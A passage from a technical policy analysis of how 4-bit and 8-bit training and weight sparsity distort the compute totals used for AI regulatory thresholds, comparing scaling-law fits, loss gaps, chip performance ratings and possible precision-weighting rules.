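| Ant Group 124B mixture-of-experts, UFP4 | BF16 | 1.39% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, after 5 and 10 trillion tokens | copies switched to BF16 | about 0.3% |

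A careful 4-bit run on a large model ends with a loss roughly 1 to 1.5 percent higher than a BF16 run, though the gap may be smaller for the very largest models. The gap appears to be much smaller for 8-bit training, although most of the evidence comes from small models.

### An error that more data does not remove

Kumar and colleagues' formula treats rounding as a loss of parameters, which a developer can make up for with a larger model. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, argue that part of the damage is permanent. They propose the formula

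$$L = \left(\frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma} + \epsilon_f + \epsilon_b + E$$

Here $\rho_N$ is the share of parameters that remain effective after rounding in the forward pass, and $\rho_D$ is the share of training tokens that remain effective after rounding in the backward pass. The exponent $\gamma$ is a fitted constant unrelated to the earlier $\gamma$. The new terms $\epsilon_f$ and $\epsilon_b$ are errors from the forward and backward passes that stay the same however large $N$ and $D$ become.

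A model with a single weight shows how such an error can arise. Suppose the best value of the weight is 0.25, the loss is the squared distance from that value, and the forward pass rounds the weight to a whole number. While the stored weight is below 0.5, the forward pass uses 0, and each update raises the weight a little. Once the weight reaches 0.5, the forward pass uses 1, and the next update lowers the weight by three times as much. The weight then takes three steps to climb back, and this cycle repeats however long training continues. The forward pass uses 1 a quarter of the time, so the average loss is $3/16$, although always using 0 would give $1/16$.

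Kim and colleagues carried out 375 runs with models of 280 to 910 million parameters, on 12.8 to 35.8 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to the 315 runs with models of up to 640 million parameters and kept the 60 runs with the largest model for testing. These are some of the fitted values:

| Format | Effective share of parameters | Persistent error, forward | Persistent error, backward |
|---|---|---|---|
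| MXFP8 (8 bits, with block scales) | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| NVFP4, with the better rounding methods | 0.92 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

The effective share of tokens was 1.00 in both formats. NVFP4's effective share of 92 percent is far above the 26 percent that Kumar and colleagues' formula implies for 4 bits. Most of the difference presumably comes from block scales and better rounding. In the new formula, NVFP4 reduces model quality mainly through the persistent error, which is about 0.023 in total, while 8-bit training has almost none.

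Kim and colleagues tested the formula by predicting the losses of runs left out of the fit, which used larger models or, in a separate fit, more tokens. They compared it with an earlier formula that has effective parameters and tokens but no persistent errors. On 84 published runs with Llama-style models, the new formula's mean squared error was up to 11 times smaller, and its predictions were off by an average of 0.10 percent of the loss, down from 0.39 percent. On their own runs, the mean squared error was 1.6 to 4.4 times smaller. Dropping the forward persistent error from the formula tripled the squared error, while dropping the backward one raised it by only 9 percent. This is good evidence for a persistent error in the forward pass but thin evidence for one in the backward pass.

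The persistent error also makes the best precision depend on the compute budget. As the budget grows, the other terms shrink and the persistent error becomes a larger share of what remains, until the speed of 4-bit arithmetic no longer makes up for it. Kim and colleagues find that if NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 runs 1.8 times as fast, the forward pass should move to 8 bits at about $10^{20}$ FLOP and the backward pass at about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

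Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra in NVFP4 with more than 100 times the larger of these budgets. Either NVFP4 was the wrong choice or the formula doesn't hold at that scale. The second is plausible, because the largest of Kim and colleagues' own runs used about $1.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

### Whether the gap shrinks with scale

Zhao and colleagues at Ant Group reached a more hopeful conclusion from a scaling study of mixture-of-experts models with 10 to 324 million parameters. The fitted gap between 4-bit and BF16 training shrank as compute increased, but some of it remained.

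This finding is compatible with a persistent error. Under Kim and colleagues' formula, NVFP4 raises the loss by 0.067 for a model with 30 million parameters trained on 600 million tokens. The increase is 0.035 with 430 million parameters and 12.8 billion tokens, and 0.026 with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. It keeps shrinking with scale but never falls below 0.023. Most of the decline happens in small models, the only ones in Ant Group's sweep, and over that range a curve that levels off would look much like one that keeps falling.

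The larger runs give mixed evidence for a persistent error. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model fits one fairly well. If its loss was near 2, a gap of 1.5 percent is 0.03, close to the 0.026 in the formula. Nemotron 3 Ultra fits badly, because an error of 0.023 would be at least 0.75 percent of any loss up to 3, but Nvidia measured a gap of about 0.3 percent.

Nvidia also found that the gap shrank as model size grew within the Nemotron 3 family. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap under 1 percent for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6 percent for one with 8 billion. But Ant Group's 124-billion-parameter model had a gap of 1.39 percent, so size alone does not guarantee a small gap.

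Theory doesn't settle the question either. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, analyse a simple linear model trained with stochastic rounding. They prove that the error can fall to zero at a fixed precision if the model and the training time grow together and the developer averages the weights over the run. Rounding in the backward pass can still slow the improvement. In one of their settings, the error falls as $F^{-1/6}$ with exact arithmetic and as $F^{-1/8}$ with rounding in both passes, where $F$ is the compute. A thousandfold increase in compute divides the error by 3.2 with exact arithmetic, but by only 2.4 with rounding. Low precision would therefore waste a growing share of compute even if the error had no permanent floor. Their simulations did better than this worst case, and results for a linear model may not carry over to language models.

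A decisive experiment would train pairs of models, one in NVFP4 and one in BF16, at four or five budgets between about $10^{20}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. The recipe and the share of layers in BF16 would stay fixed, and every run would continue until the learning rate reached its final value. The experimenters should report the gap in loss as an absolute difference, because percentages hide whether it has levelled off. They should also test each finished 4-bit model with BF16 arithmetic, since rounding during the test adds loss unrelated to what the model learned.

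The large runs so far suggest that the persistent error in Nvidia's latest recipe is smaller than Kim and colleagues estimated, but they don't show that it is zero.

### From a loss gap to lost compute

A loss gap of 1 percent sounds negligible, but it matters in comparison with the removable part of the loss, $R = L - E$, which is only a small share of a good model's loss. In well-balanced runs $R$ falls as $C^{-s}$, where $s = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If low precision raises the loss by a fraction $g$, a BF16 run could have stopped when its removable loss was still $R + gL$. The low-precision run therefore used more compute than its BF16 equivalent by the factor

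$$\frac{C}{C_{\text{BF16}}} = \left(1 + \frac{gL}{R}\right)^{1/s}$$

If a BF16 run ends at a loss of 2.0, a gap of 0.8 percent puts the low-precision run at 2.016. With Hoffmann and colleagues' original constants, $E$ is 1.69 and $s$ is about 0.154. The removable loss is 0.31, the gap is 5 percent of it, and the factor is 1.39, so a declared $10^{25}$ FLOP would correspond to $7.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of BF16-equivalent compute. With the refitted constants, $E$ is 1.82 and $s$ is 0.178. The removable loss is 0.18, the gap is 9 percent of it, and the factor is 1.60, so the same declared compute would correspond to $6.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

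| Loss gap at a loss of 2.0 | Factor, original constants | Factor, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.8% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.2% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.5% | 1.8 | 2.3 |

These factors are illustrative. Both sets of constants come from models trained on other data with another tokenizer, and the floor $E$ differs between datasets. A small change in $E$ changes the factors a lot, which is the main reason the two columns disagree.

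One Nvidia experiment allows a rough check because it measured the extra training directly. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, the final loss was a percentage point further above BF16's with MXFP4 than with NVFP4. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* reports that MXFP4 needed 36 percent more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. For that model size and gap, the loss formula predicts 54 percent more tokens with the original constants and 115 percent more with the refitted ones. Both predictions are too high, so the factors in the table probably are too, especially those in the last column.

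The factor also depends on which BF16 run serves as the equivalent. The table assumes a run with a good balance between model size and training tokens, but when a small model has already seen very many tokens, extra ones improve it very little. For Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, the refitted formula implies that a higher-precision run of the same size would have matched the NVFP4 loss after about 2 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, a factor of five instead of 2.3. The factor of five is hardly credible because the refitted constants did so badly in the check above, but it shows why BF16-equivalent compute needs a well-balanced run as its reference.

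If the loss gap stays at 0.016 as compute increases, the factor grows with the budget because the removable loss shrinks. The starting point is a run that reaches a loss of 2.0, which takes about $1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP with the original constants and $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ with the refitted ones.

| Compute relative to the starting run | Factor, original constants | Factor, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
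| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

The last two rows correspond roughly to the European and Californian thresholds. If the gap instead shrank in proportion to the removable loss, by about a third with each tenfold increase in compute, the factor would stay at 1.4 or 1.6 at every budget. If the gap shrank more slowly than that, the factor would still grow with compute.

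Eight-bit training drifts much less. The persistent errors that Kim and colleagues fitted for MXFP8 add up to about 0.0025. At a loss of 2.0, a gap of that size means a factor of 1.05 to 1.08, and even at a thousand times the budget the factor would be no more than 1.3.

Low precision gives a developer a net saving only if it speeds up training by more than this factor. *Dory1.0-4B* reports that NVFP4 made training about 20 percent faster overall than BF16. By the formula above, a loss gap of 0.3 to 0.4 percent would cancel that speedup. A developer who gets a twofold or threefold speedup from newer chips can accept a much larger gap.

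### Benchmark scores and rare facts

Loss gaps have so far left little trace in benchmark results. Nvidia tested both versions of its 12-billion-parameter model, running each in BF16:

| Benchmark group | FP8 training | NVFP4 training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| Mathematics | 86.2 | 86.9 |
| Multilingual | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Code | 59.5 | 56.7 |
| Common sense | 77.3 | 76.8 |

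The 4-bit model is ahead in three groups and behind in two. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, the scores were 62.62 and 62.58. Nvidia suspects that noise caused the drop in coding.

Two further results from Nvidia fit this pattern. The Nemotron 3 model with 8 billion active parameters scored similarly whether it was trained in BF16 or NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching a sister model from NVFP4 to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens lowered the loss but produced no lasting improvement on any benchmark, and Nvidia kept the 4-bit version.

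Benchmarks are too noisy to prove that the two kinds of training are equally good. When Agrusa and colleagues trained the same model three times, the MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6 percent of the score for the larger model and 10 percent for the smaller one. Code scores varied by 6 to 7 percent, more than the drop Nvidia saw. The improved recipe lowered the smaller model's loss, but the model scored 27.6 on MMLU-Pro, against 29.7 with the original recipe. Variation this large could easily hide a difference in compute of a factor of 1.5. Equal scores still rule out a collapse in ability, and they make the highest factors in the tables above less plausible.

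Running every finished model in BF16 may also put 4-bit training at a disadvantage. Developers often round a model's weights after training to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding harms a model more if it was trained on more tokens per parameter, and less if it was trained in low precision. Some of the BF16-trained model's lead could therefore disappear once both models run in 4 bits.

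However, loss doesn't always reveal important damage. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies and varied how often each person appeared, from once to 256 times. They tested the models on facts such as a person's birth city or employer. With NVFP4, a fact had to appear 1.32 times as often as with BF16 to be recalled equally well, although the validation loss differed by only 0.5 percent. When they mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the multiplier rose to 1.52 and the loss gap to about 2 percent.

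The average loss hardly moved in the first experiment because half of the tokens that state a fact belonged to people who appeared 256 times, and both models predicted those tokens well. NVFP4 raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 on facts that appeared one to four times, but those facts made up only a tiny part of the average.

Rounding only the backward pass raised the overall loss by 0.1 percent, but the model needed 1.13 times as many exposures. Kim and colleagues recommend using 4 bits in the backward pass first because it adds less loss there. Following that advice may reduce the model's rare knowledge without the developer noticing.

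Even when Lu and Zhang compared models at equal validation loss, NVFP4 needed about 1.2 times as many exposures. BF16-equivalent compute, which depends only on loss, would then overstate how many rare facts a 4-bit model knows. The result is fragile on web text, where the multiplier fell to 1.11 when both models ran in BF16, with a margin of error that includes no difference. Lu and Zhang used models with at most about 100 million parameters and simulated the 4-bit arithmetic on a single graphics card. Nobody has repeated the test on a large model. It deserves repeating because the specialised knowledge that regulators worry about is probably rare in training text.

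Closing the loss gap does not fully restore the missing facts. In the biography experiment, an adapted version of Nvidia's recipe removed 60 percent of the loss gap but only 42 percent of the extra exposures needed. Lu and Zhang also tried Nvidia's suggestion of switching to BF16 near the end of training. The model learned rare facts seen only before the switch as poorly as in a run entirely in NVFP4, and rare facts seen only after the switch still showed about half of the deficit.

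## Weighting operations by precision

Two models trained with the same number of operations, one in 16 bits and the other in 4, reach slightly different losses, but current counting rules do not adjust for precision. The European Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". The Frontier Model Forum recommends the same because it considers the total number of operations the main driver of capabilities, though it acknowledges that the workload behind an operation may vary with precision.

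Erben and colleagues agree, arguing that a model trained in FP32 is only marginally better than one trained in FP16 with the same number of operations. They extend this conclusion to FP8. However, going from 32 bits to 16 is a weak test, and none of these three documents presents evidence about 4-bit training. The Commission's guidelines date from July 2025, and the Commission has committed to reviewing them when changes in technology or the market make it necessary.

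California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds in "integer or floating-point operations". That wording attaches no weights, so the natural reading is that every operation counts once. Including integers also avoids a problem in the European rules. The AI Act's threshold is in floating-point operations, and the Commission's rule on equal counting refers only to floating-point precision, so a provider that trained a model in 8-bit integers could argue that it had performed hardly any floating-point operations. The Commission would probably reject that argument, but it could rule it out by adding integers to the guidelines.

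The alternative is to give less weight to operations in shorter formats. Researchers and governments already do this for other purposes, basing the weight on bits, speed, energy or chip capacity.

### Bits and speed

Kumar and colleagues weight each operation by the number of bits, $P$:

$$C = \frac{6}{16}NDP$$

This gives the usual $6ND$ in 16 bits, $3ND$ in 8 bits and $1.5ND$ in 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues needed the formula to find which precision gives the lowest loss for a fixed budget, so $C$ stands for the resources a run uses. Even as a measure of resources it is approximate, because overhead, as they note, makes the real savings smaller.

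Weighting declared compute by precision would require a rule for which bits to count. An NVFP4 number takes 4 bits, or 4.5 with its share of the scale factor, so including the scale factor would raise the total by an eighth. Most 4-bit runs also keep some layers in BF16, so a developer would have to report how many operations ran in each format.

Kim and colleagues use speed instead. They divide the operations in each pass by how much faster the format runs than BF16:

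$$C = 2ND\left(\frac{1-p_f}{\lambda_8} + \frac{p_f}{\lambda_4}\right) + 4ND\left(\frac{1-p_b}{\lambda_8} + \frac{p_b}{\lambda_4}\right)$$

The first term covers the forward pass and the second the backward pass. A share $p_f$ or $p_b$ of the model's layers uses NVFP4, which runs $\lambda_4$ times as fast as BF16, and the rest use the 8-bit format MXFP8, which runs $\lambda_8$ times as fast. (The full formula allows different speedups in the two passes.) Take the model from the beginning, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. If the forward pass runs in MXFP8 at 1.8 times the BF16 speed and the backward pass in NVFP4 at 3 times, the cost is

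$$10^{24} \times \left(\frac{2}{1.8} + \frac{4}{3}\right) = 2.4 \times 10^{24}$$

instead of $6 \times 10^{24}$.

Kim and colleagues call their unit "BF16-equivalent FLOPs", which is easy to confuse with BF16-equivalent compute as defined earlier. Their figure is the number of BF16 operations that would take as much chip time as the run did, while BF16-equivalent compute is the number that would reach the same loss. If 4-bit arithmetic were three times as fast as BF16 and did not harm the model, their figure would be a third of the run's operation count, and BF16-equivalent compute would equal the full count.

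A weight based on speed also changes with the chip. If the model above ran entirely in NVFP4 at the peak speeds on Nvidia's data sheets, its weighted total would be $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ on a GB200, $1.0 \times 10^{24}$ on a GB300 and $0.7 \times 10^{24}$ on a Rubin. On Huawei's Ascend chips, which do the arithmetic for 4-bit training in BF16, it would be the full $6 \times 10^{24}$, even though the model would be equally good in all four cases.

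### Energy and the BitNet coefficient

Erben and colleagues apply a weight based on energy to BitNet, a 2023 design for language models with one-bit weights. Each weight can be only $+1$ or $-1$, so multiplying by it means keeping a number or flipping its sign. They take the energy figures for a 30-billion-parameter model from the BitNet paper:

| | Multiplications | Additions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
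| Ordinary model in FP16 | 5.21 | 2.45 | 7.66 |
| BitNet | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The ordinary model uses 38.3 times as much energy. Erben and colleagues divide the usual coefficient of 6 by this ratio and suggest that the count for the lower-energy models could fall from $6ND$ to $0.16ND$.

In the same passage they recommend counting the operations actually performed rather than "theoretical full-precision equivalents". But $0.16ND$ is a full-precision equivalent, because it is the number of FP16 operations that would use as much energy as BitNet does. Using this figure also conflicts with the annex of their study, where they recommend counting every operation equally regardless of precision.

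One-bit weights remove the multiplications from the forward pass but not the additions, which leaves about $N$ operations per token instead of $2N$. The gradient for a layer's inputs also uses the one-bit weights, so it takes about $N$ as well. The gradient for the weights still takes $2N$, because it combines activations with output gradients, and neither is limited to $+1$ and $-1$. Training on $D$ tokens therefore takes about $4ND$ operations, a coefficient 25 times that of Erben and colleagues.

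On ordinary chips there may be no saving. Kumar and colleagues cite BitNet as an example of rounding weights during training, but note that rounding only the weights doesn't reduce training compute, because the chip still multiplies in high precision. The count is then the full $6ND$. Erben and colleagues describe $0.16ND$ in a footnote as an estimate of inference compute, but they calculate it from the training coefficient of 6 instead of the inference coefficient of 2.

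If this coefficient were used for a declared total, a BitNet run would reach the European threshold of $10^{25}$ only after about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ operations by the usual formula, nearly four times California's threshold. Regulators should ignore the coefficient and follow the advice to count actual operations.

### Chip capacity and H100-equivalents

US export controls rate chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by bits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the same measure and gives the formula as

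$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add pairs, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform without sparsity, and the factor of two counts each pair as two operations. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is $989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$. In FP8 the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the rating stays the same. An export-control official can therefore rate a chip without knowing what the buyer will do with it.

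*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) rewrote the US control on advanced chips, partly to simplify the calculations. TPP was still in use in January 2026, when a Bureau of Industry and Security rule (2026) opened case-by-case review for some chip exports to China. To qualify for that review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

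On recent chips, multiplying by bits no longer gives the same rating in every format. The peak speeds given earlier imply these values:

| Chip | TPP in BF16 | TPP in FP8 | TPP in NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

This causes a problem in the draft treaty, which requires monitoring of any cluster with a capacity above 16 "H100-equivalents". It defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FP16 operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions agree for an H100, but a Rubin chip counts as 4.0 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed and 8.8 by its highest TPP. An unmonitored cluster could therefore contain three Rubin chips by the first definition but only one by the second. The draft should specify the highest TPP across all formats.

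For training totals, a party instead counts either the total operations in the format used or the equivalent number of FP16 operations, whichever is higher. Each operation in a format shorter than 16 bits, such as a 4-bit operation, therefore counts as one. An FP32 operation would count as two if equivalence depends on the number of bits, but the draft doesn't specify whether it does.

Combining this rule with a capacity limit based on TPP weakens the limit, which is meant to make an illegally large run infeasibly slow on unmonitored hardware. The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. At 40 percent utilization, 16 H100-equivalents would need about five years to perform that many operations in 16 bits. A cluster with the same TPP has four times the peak speed in 4 bits, so it would need only 15 months at the same utilization. Real 4-bit runs reach a smaller share of their peak,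 so the true figure is somewhere in between, but two or three years might be short enough to tempt a government.

Capacity measures also become outdated. Composite theoretical performance, an earlier US measure, took the length of numbers into account too. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) explains that government agencies concluded the measure had failed to keep up with computer architecture. The measure gave similar ratings to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialised high-performance machines of greater military value.

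### One run under each rule

Moving a single operation from 16 bits to 4 reduces its weight to a quarter under a rule based on bits or TPP. Under a rule based on speed, the weight falls to a third at the speedup Kim and colleagues assume, or to a ninth at a Rubin chip's peak. The operation's effect on learning is hard to isolate because researchers measure the loss of whole runs, most of which keep some layers in BF16.

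A fair test therefore compares the rules on a whole run. In the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Agrusa and colleagues trained, the last 15 percent of the layers stayed in BF16 and the loss gap was below 0.81 percent. Nvidia's comparison of two 4-bit formats allows a rough conversion of that gap into compute, because a difference of one percentage point in loss there was equivalent to 36 percent more tokens. At that rate, a gap of 0.81 percent is equivalent to a factor of $1.36^{0.81} \approx 1.28$ in compute, and the correct weight for the whole run would be $1/1.28$, or about 0.78.

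If the linear layers account for 96 percent of the operations, as in a similar model from Qwen, about 82 percent of the run used 4 bits. The rules then give these results:

| Rule | Weight of the whole run | Error relative to 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1.00 | 1.3 times too high |
| Bits | 0.39 | 2.0 times too low |
| Speed, at GB300 peaks | 0.32 | 2.4 times too low |
| Speed, at Rubin peaks | 0.28 | 2.8 times too low |

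Equal counting is clearly the closest here, but its advantage is smaller for small dense models, in which more of the work stays in 16 bits. For an 8-billion-parameter model with the same operation mix as Llama 3 8B, weighting by bits gives 0.51, while the gap of just under 1.2 percent that Agrusa and colleagues found for a model of that size implies about 0.69. Compared with that estimate, equal counting is 1.4 times too high and weighting by bits is 1.4 times too low. The conversion rate comes from a single experiment, so these results could easily shift by 10 or 20 percent.

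For 8-bit training, counting all operations equally is clearly more accurate than weighting them by bits. By the earlier estimate, equal counting overstates a run's compute by less than 10 percent, whereas weighting by bits would cut the total by up to half.

Weights based on bits, speed and energy are sensible measures of the resources a run uses, but not of learning, because engineers choose short formats to use fewer resources without lowering quality. The better this works, the further the weighted total falls below BF16-equivalent compute.

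Speed is still indirect evidence about learning. Low precision is worthwhile only if the speedup outweighs the harm to learning, so if a developer chooses precision well, BF16-equivalent compute should lie between the speed-weighted count and the equal count. This comparison requires the speedup achieved over the whole run, not the peak ratio.

Equal counting could therefore become less accurate as chips improve. If a later chip makes 4-bit training four times as fast as BF16, a developer could accept a waste factor of three and still finish sooner, and equal counting would overstate the run's compute threefold.

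### Objections to equal counting

A strong reason to count all operations equally is that weighting them by precision would reward developers for switching to lower-precision formats. Suppose a company plans a mixture-of-experts run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, twice the European threshold. If it used NVFP4 with 15 percent of the linear layers in BF16, weighting by bits would reduce the count to $7.8 \times 10^{24}$. The company would avoid the stricter rules and still have a model nearly as good.

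Equal counting is also easier to apply, because an analytic count needs no record of which layers ran in which format.

Critics can object that the loss gap is real and always distorts the count in the same direction. A developer that trains in 4 bits declares more compute than its model benefited from, so it may face obligations that a BF16 developer with an equally good model avoids.

That is true, but the distortion is small compared with others that regulators accept. If better algorithms are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, a factor of 1.3 is about three and a half months of progress. The AI Act also lets a provider argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and a measured loss gap would be good evidence for a model just over the threshold. The objection would be much stronger if the gap persisted at large scale, because by the estimates above, the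 waste would then be a factor of two or more near $10^{25}$ FLOP.

Another objection to equal counting is that a one-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, however little the model learns from it. Kumar and colleagues warn that training below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to keep the same loss. With the constants used earlier, their formula implies that a model trained in 2 bits has only about 7 percent as many effective parameters as the same model in 16 bits, so equal counting would overstate the training many times over.

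By the same formula, a 4-bit run keeps about 27 percent of the effective parameters of a 16-bit run, close to the 25 percent weight that counting by bits assigns. Weighting by bits would be the better rule if the formula held for current 4-bit training, but large NVFP4 runs have done far better than it predicts. Its figure for 2 bits could be just as much of an underestimate.

The missing floor is mostly a theoretical problem for now. A developer has no reason to pay for training that teaches the model very little, unless the chip is fast enough in that format to make the run worthwhile. Any error would also bring too many models under the rules rather than too few. The Commission could wait until someone trains a large model below 4 bits and then set a lower weight based on that run.

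It would help to define in advance what counts as one operation when numbers are only one or a few bits long. A processor can compare 64 pairs of bits in one instruction, which a developer could count as one operation or as more than a hundred. Calculating the total from the shapes of the matrices avoids this ambiguity, because the result doesn't depend on how the chip does the arithmetic.

### Weights fitted to loss

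A better weight would be based on loss. For each format, researchers would find the smallest BF16 run that reaches the same loss as a low-precision run, then divide the BF16 run's operation count by that of the low-precision run. Multiplying a declared total by this weight would give BF16-equivalent compute.

Kim and colleagues' scaling law contains everything needed to calculate such a weight. For a run with a good balance between model size and data, it works out as

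$$w = \left(\rho_N^{-s} + \frac{\epsilon_f + \epsilon_b}{R}\right)^{-1/s}$$

Here $\rho_N$ is the effective share of parameters and $\epsilon_f + \epsilon_b$ is the persistent error, as before. $R$ is the removable loss of a BF16 run with the same number of operations, and $s$ is the fitted rate at which $R$ falls with compute, about 0.24. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, $R$ is about 0.175. For NVFP4, $\rho_N$ is 0.922 and $\epsilon_f + \epsilon_b$ is 0.0227, so the expression in brackets is 1.149 and the weight is 0.56.

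| Operations in the run | Weight for MXFP8 | Weight for NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.83 | 0.24 |

According to this fit, a 4-bit operation is worth more than three quarters of a BF16 operation in a small run but less than a quarter at $10^{24}$, so no single weight for a format would be right at every scale. The last row is also unreliable, because it extrapolates to more than 6,000 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The thresholds are at $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$, so a regulator who adopted the table would be relying on its least certain row.

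The weight also depends on the recipe. Kim and colleagues trained a 430-million-parameter model with several combinations of published 4-bit techniques. With NVFP4 in both passes, the loss was 1.07 to 1.69 percent higher than with BF16. In their fitted law, using stochastic rounding without its usual rotation in the backward pass nearly triples the persistent error from that pass. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, this lowers the weight from 0.56 to 0.43, although the format and the number of operations are the same.

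The effect of the short format also depends on which layers use it. Kim and colleagues tested models in which half of the layers used NVFP4 in the backward pass and the other half used MXFP8. The loss rose by 33 percent of the difference between the two formats when the first and last layers stayed in MXFP8, and by 71 percent when the middle layers did. Both versions perform the same number of 4-bit operations, so a fixed weight per operation can't be right for both.

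A usable weight would therefore need agreed reference runs for each format and recipe. These could be paired like the runs proposed earlier for testing whether the loss gap shrinks with scale. For one recipe, five pairs spaced evenly on a log scale from $10^{20}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP would take about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, two thirds of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3. Even then, the runs in the largest pair would each use only a tenth of the compute set by the European threshold.

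Training recipes also improve quickly, so a weight measured on last year's techniques would be too low for this year's models. That error is more dangerous than the error from counting all operations equally, because it would let capable models fall below a threshold. Developers would also have a reason to claim a worse recipe to get a lower weight, and many keep their recipes secret.

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by leaving the weight at 1 unless a developer shows that it should be lower. To show this, the developer would have to train the same model in low precision and in BF16, using its actual recipe and a meaningful fraction of the full budget, and give the regulator both loss curves. The developer would pay for these runs, and would choose to do them only when its declared total was slightly above a threshold.

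## Sparsity: operations skipped by the chip or by the model

Engineers use the word "sparsity" for two techniques that reduce the number of operations a run performs. In 2:4 structured sparsity, two of every four weights in a matrix are zero, and the chip skips the multiplications that involve them. In a mixture of experts, the model sends each token through only some of its parameters. Structured sparsity matters to declared compute mainly because it doubles the peak speeds on data sheets. Mixture of experts matters more because it lets a model reach a much lower loss than a dense model trained with the same number of operations.

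### Two of every four weights

Suppose a block of four neighbouring weights is 0.9, −0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. The simplest way to make the block sparse is to set the two smallest weights to zero, which leaves 0.9, 0, 0.5 and 0. The chip stores only 0.9 and 0.5, each with a two-bit index that records its position. It uses the indices to pick out the first and third of the four matching inputs, and performs two multiplications instead of four.

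2:4 sparsity makes a matrix multiplication up to twice as fast. Only one of the two factors can be sparse, and its blocks of four values must run along the direction in which the chip sums products (Qin, 2026, *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*). For 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's Blackwell chips require a stricter pattern, which keeps four of every eight values and drops the others in pairs.

Data sheets often give the sparse peak, which is twice the dense one. On an H100, the sparse BF16 peak therefore equals the dense FP8 peak. The table applies each peak to the 16-bit run from the beginning, a dense model with 100 billion parameters that took 4.2 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization:

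| H100 peak used | Trillion operations per second | Hardware count (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, dense | 989 | $6.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| BF16, sparse | 1,978 | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| FP8, dense | 1,978 | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| FP8, sparse | 3,956 | $2.4 \times 10^{25}$ |

Only the first row is correct. Using the sparse peak doubles the count and wrongly puts the model above the European threshold. The doubled count would not occur if the developer had also measured utilization against the sparse peak, since it would then have reported 20 percent. Developers who publish a utilization figure should therefore state whether they measured it against a dense or sparse peak, and the number format of that peak.

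### 2:4 sparsity in training

No frontier model developer appears to have reported a pretraining run with 2:4 sparsity. The best recent evidence comes from *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026), for which Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues trained much smaller models at Meta, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Weights change during training, so the software has to choose the zeros repeatedly. With simple pruning, a weight that slips from second to third largest in magnitude in its block jumps to zero, which disturbs learning. Madhyastha and colleagues instead move every weight towards zero by the second-smallest magnitude in the block. The example block becomes 0.7, 0, 0.3 and 0, and a weight about to be pruned is already close to zero.

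They applied sparsity to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. Each of these layers has two weight matrices. These are the training losses of the 1-billion-parameter model:

| What was sparse | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.758 |
| First weight matrix | 2.784 |
| Both weight matrices | 2.844 |
| Activations, in the 2:4 pattern | 2.755 |

Making both matrices sparse raised the loss by 3.1 percent, at least twice the gap of a careful 4-bit run. Sparse activations did no harm because the model's activation function already sets more than 90 percent of them to zero. The final recipe combined sparse weights with even sparser activations and finished with dense training. After 30,000 sparse and 30,000 dense steps, the smaller model's loss was 2.755, which matched the dense model's to within noise. The larger model took 10,000 sparse and 38,000 dense steps and reached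 a loss of 1.866, compared with 1.863 for the dense model.

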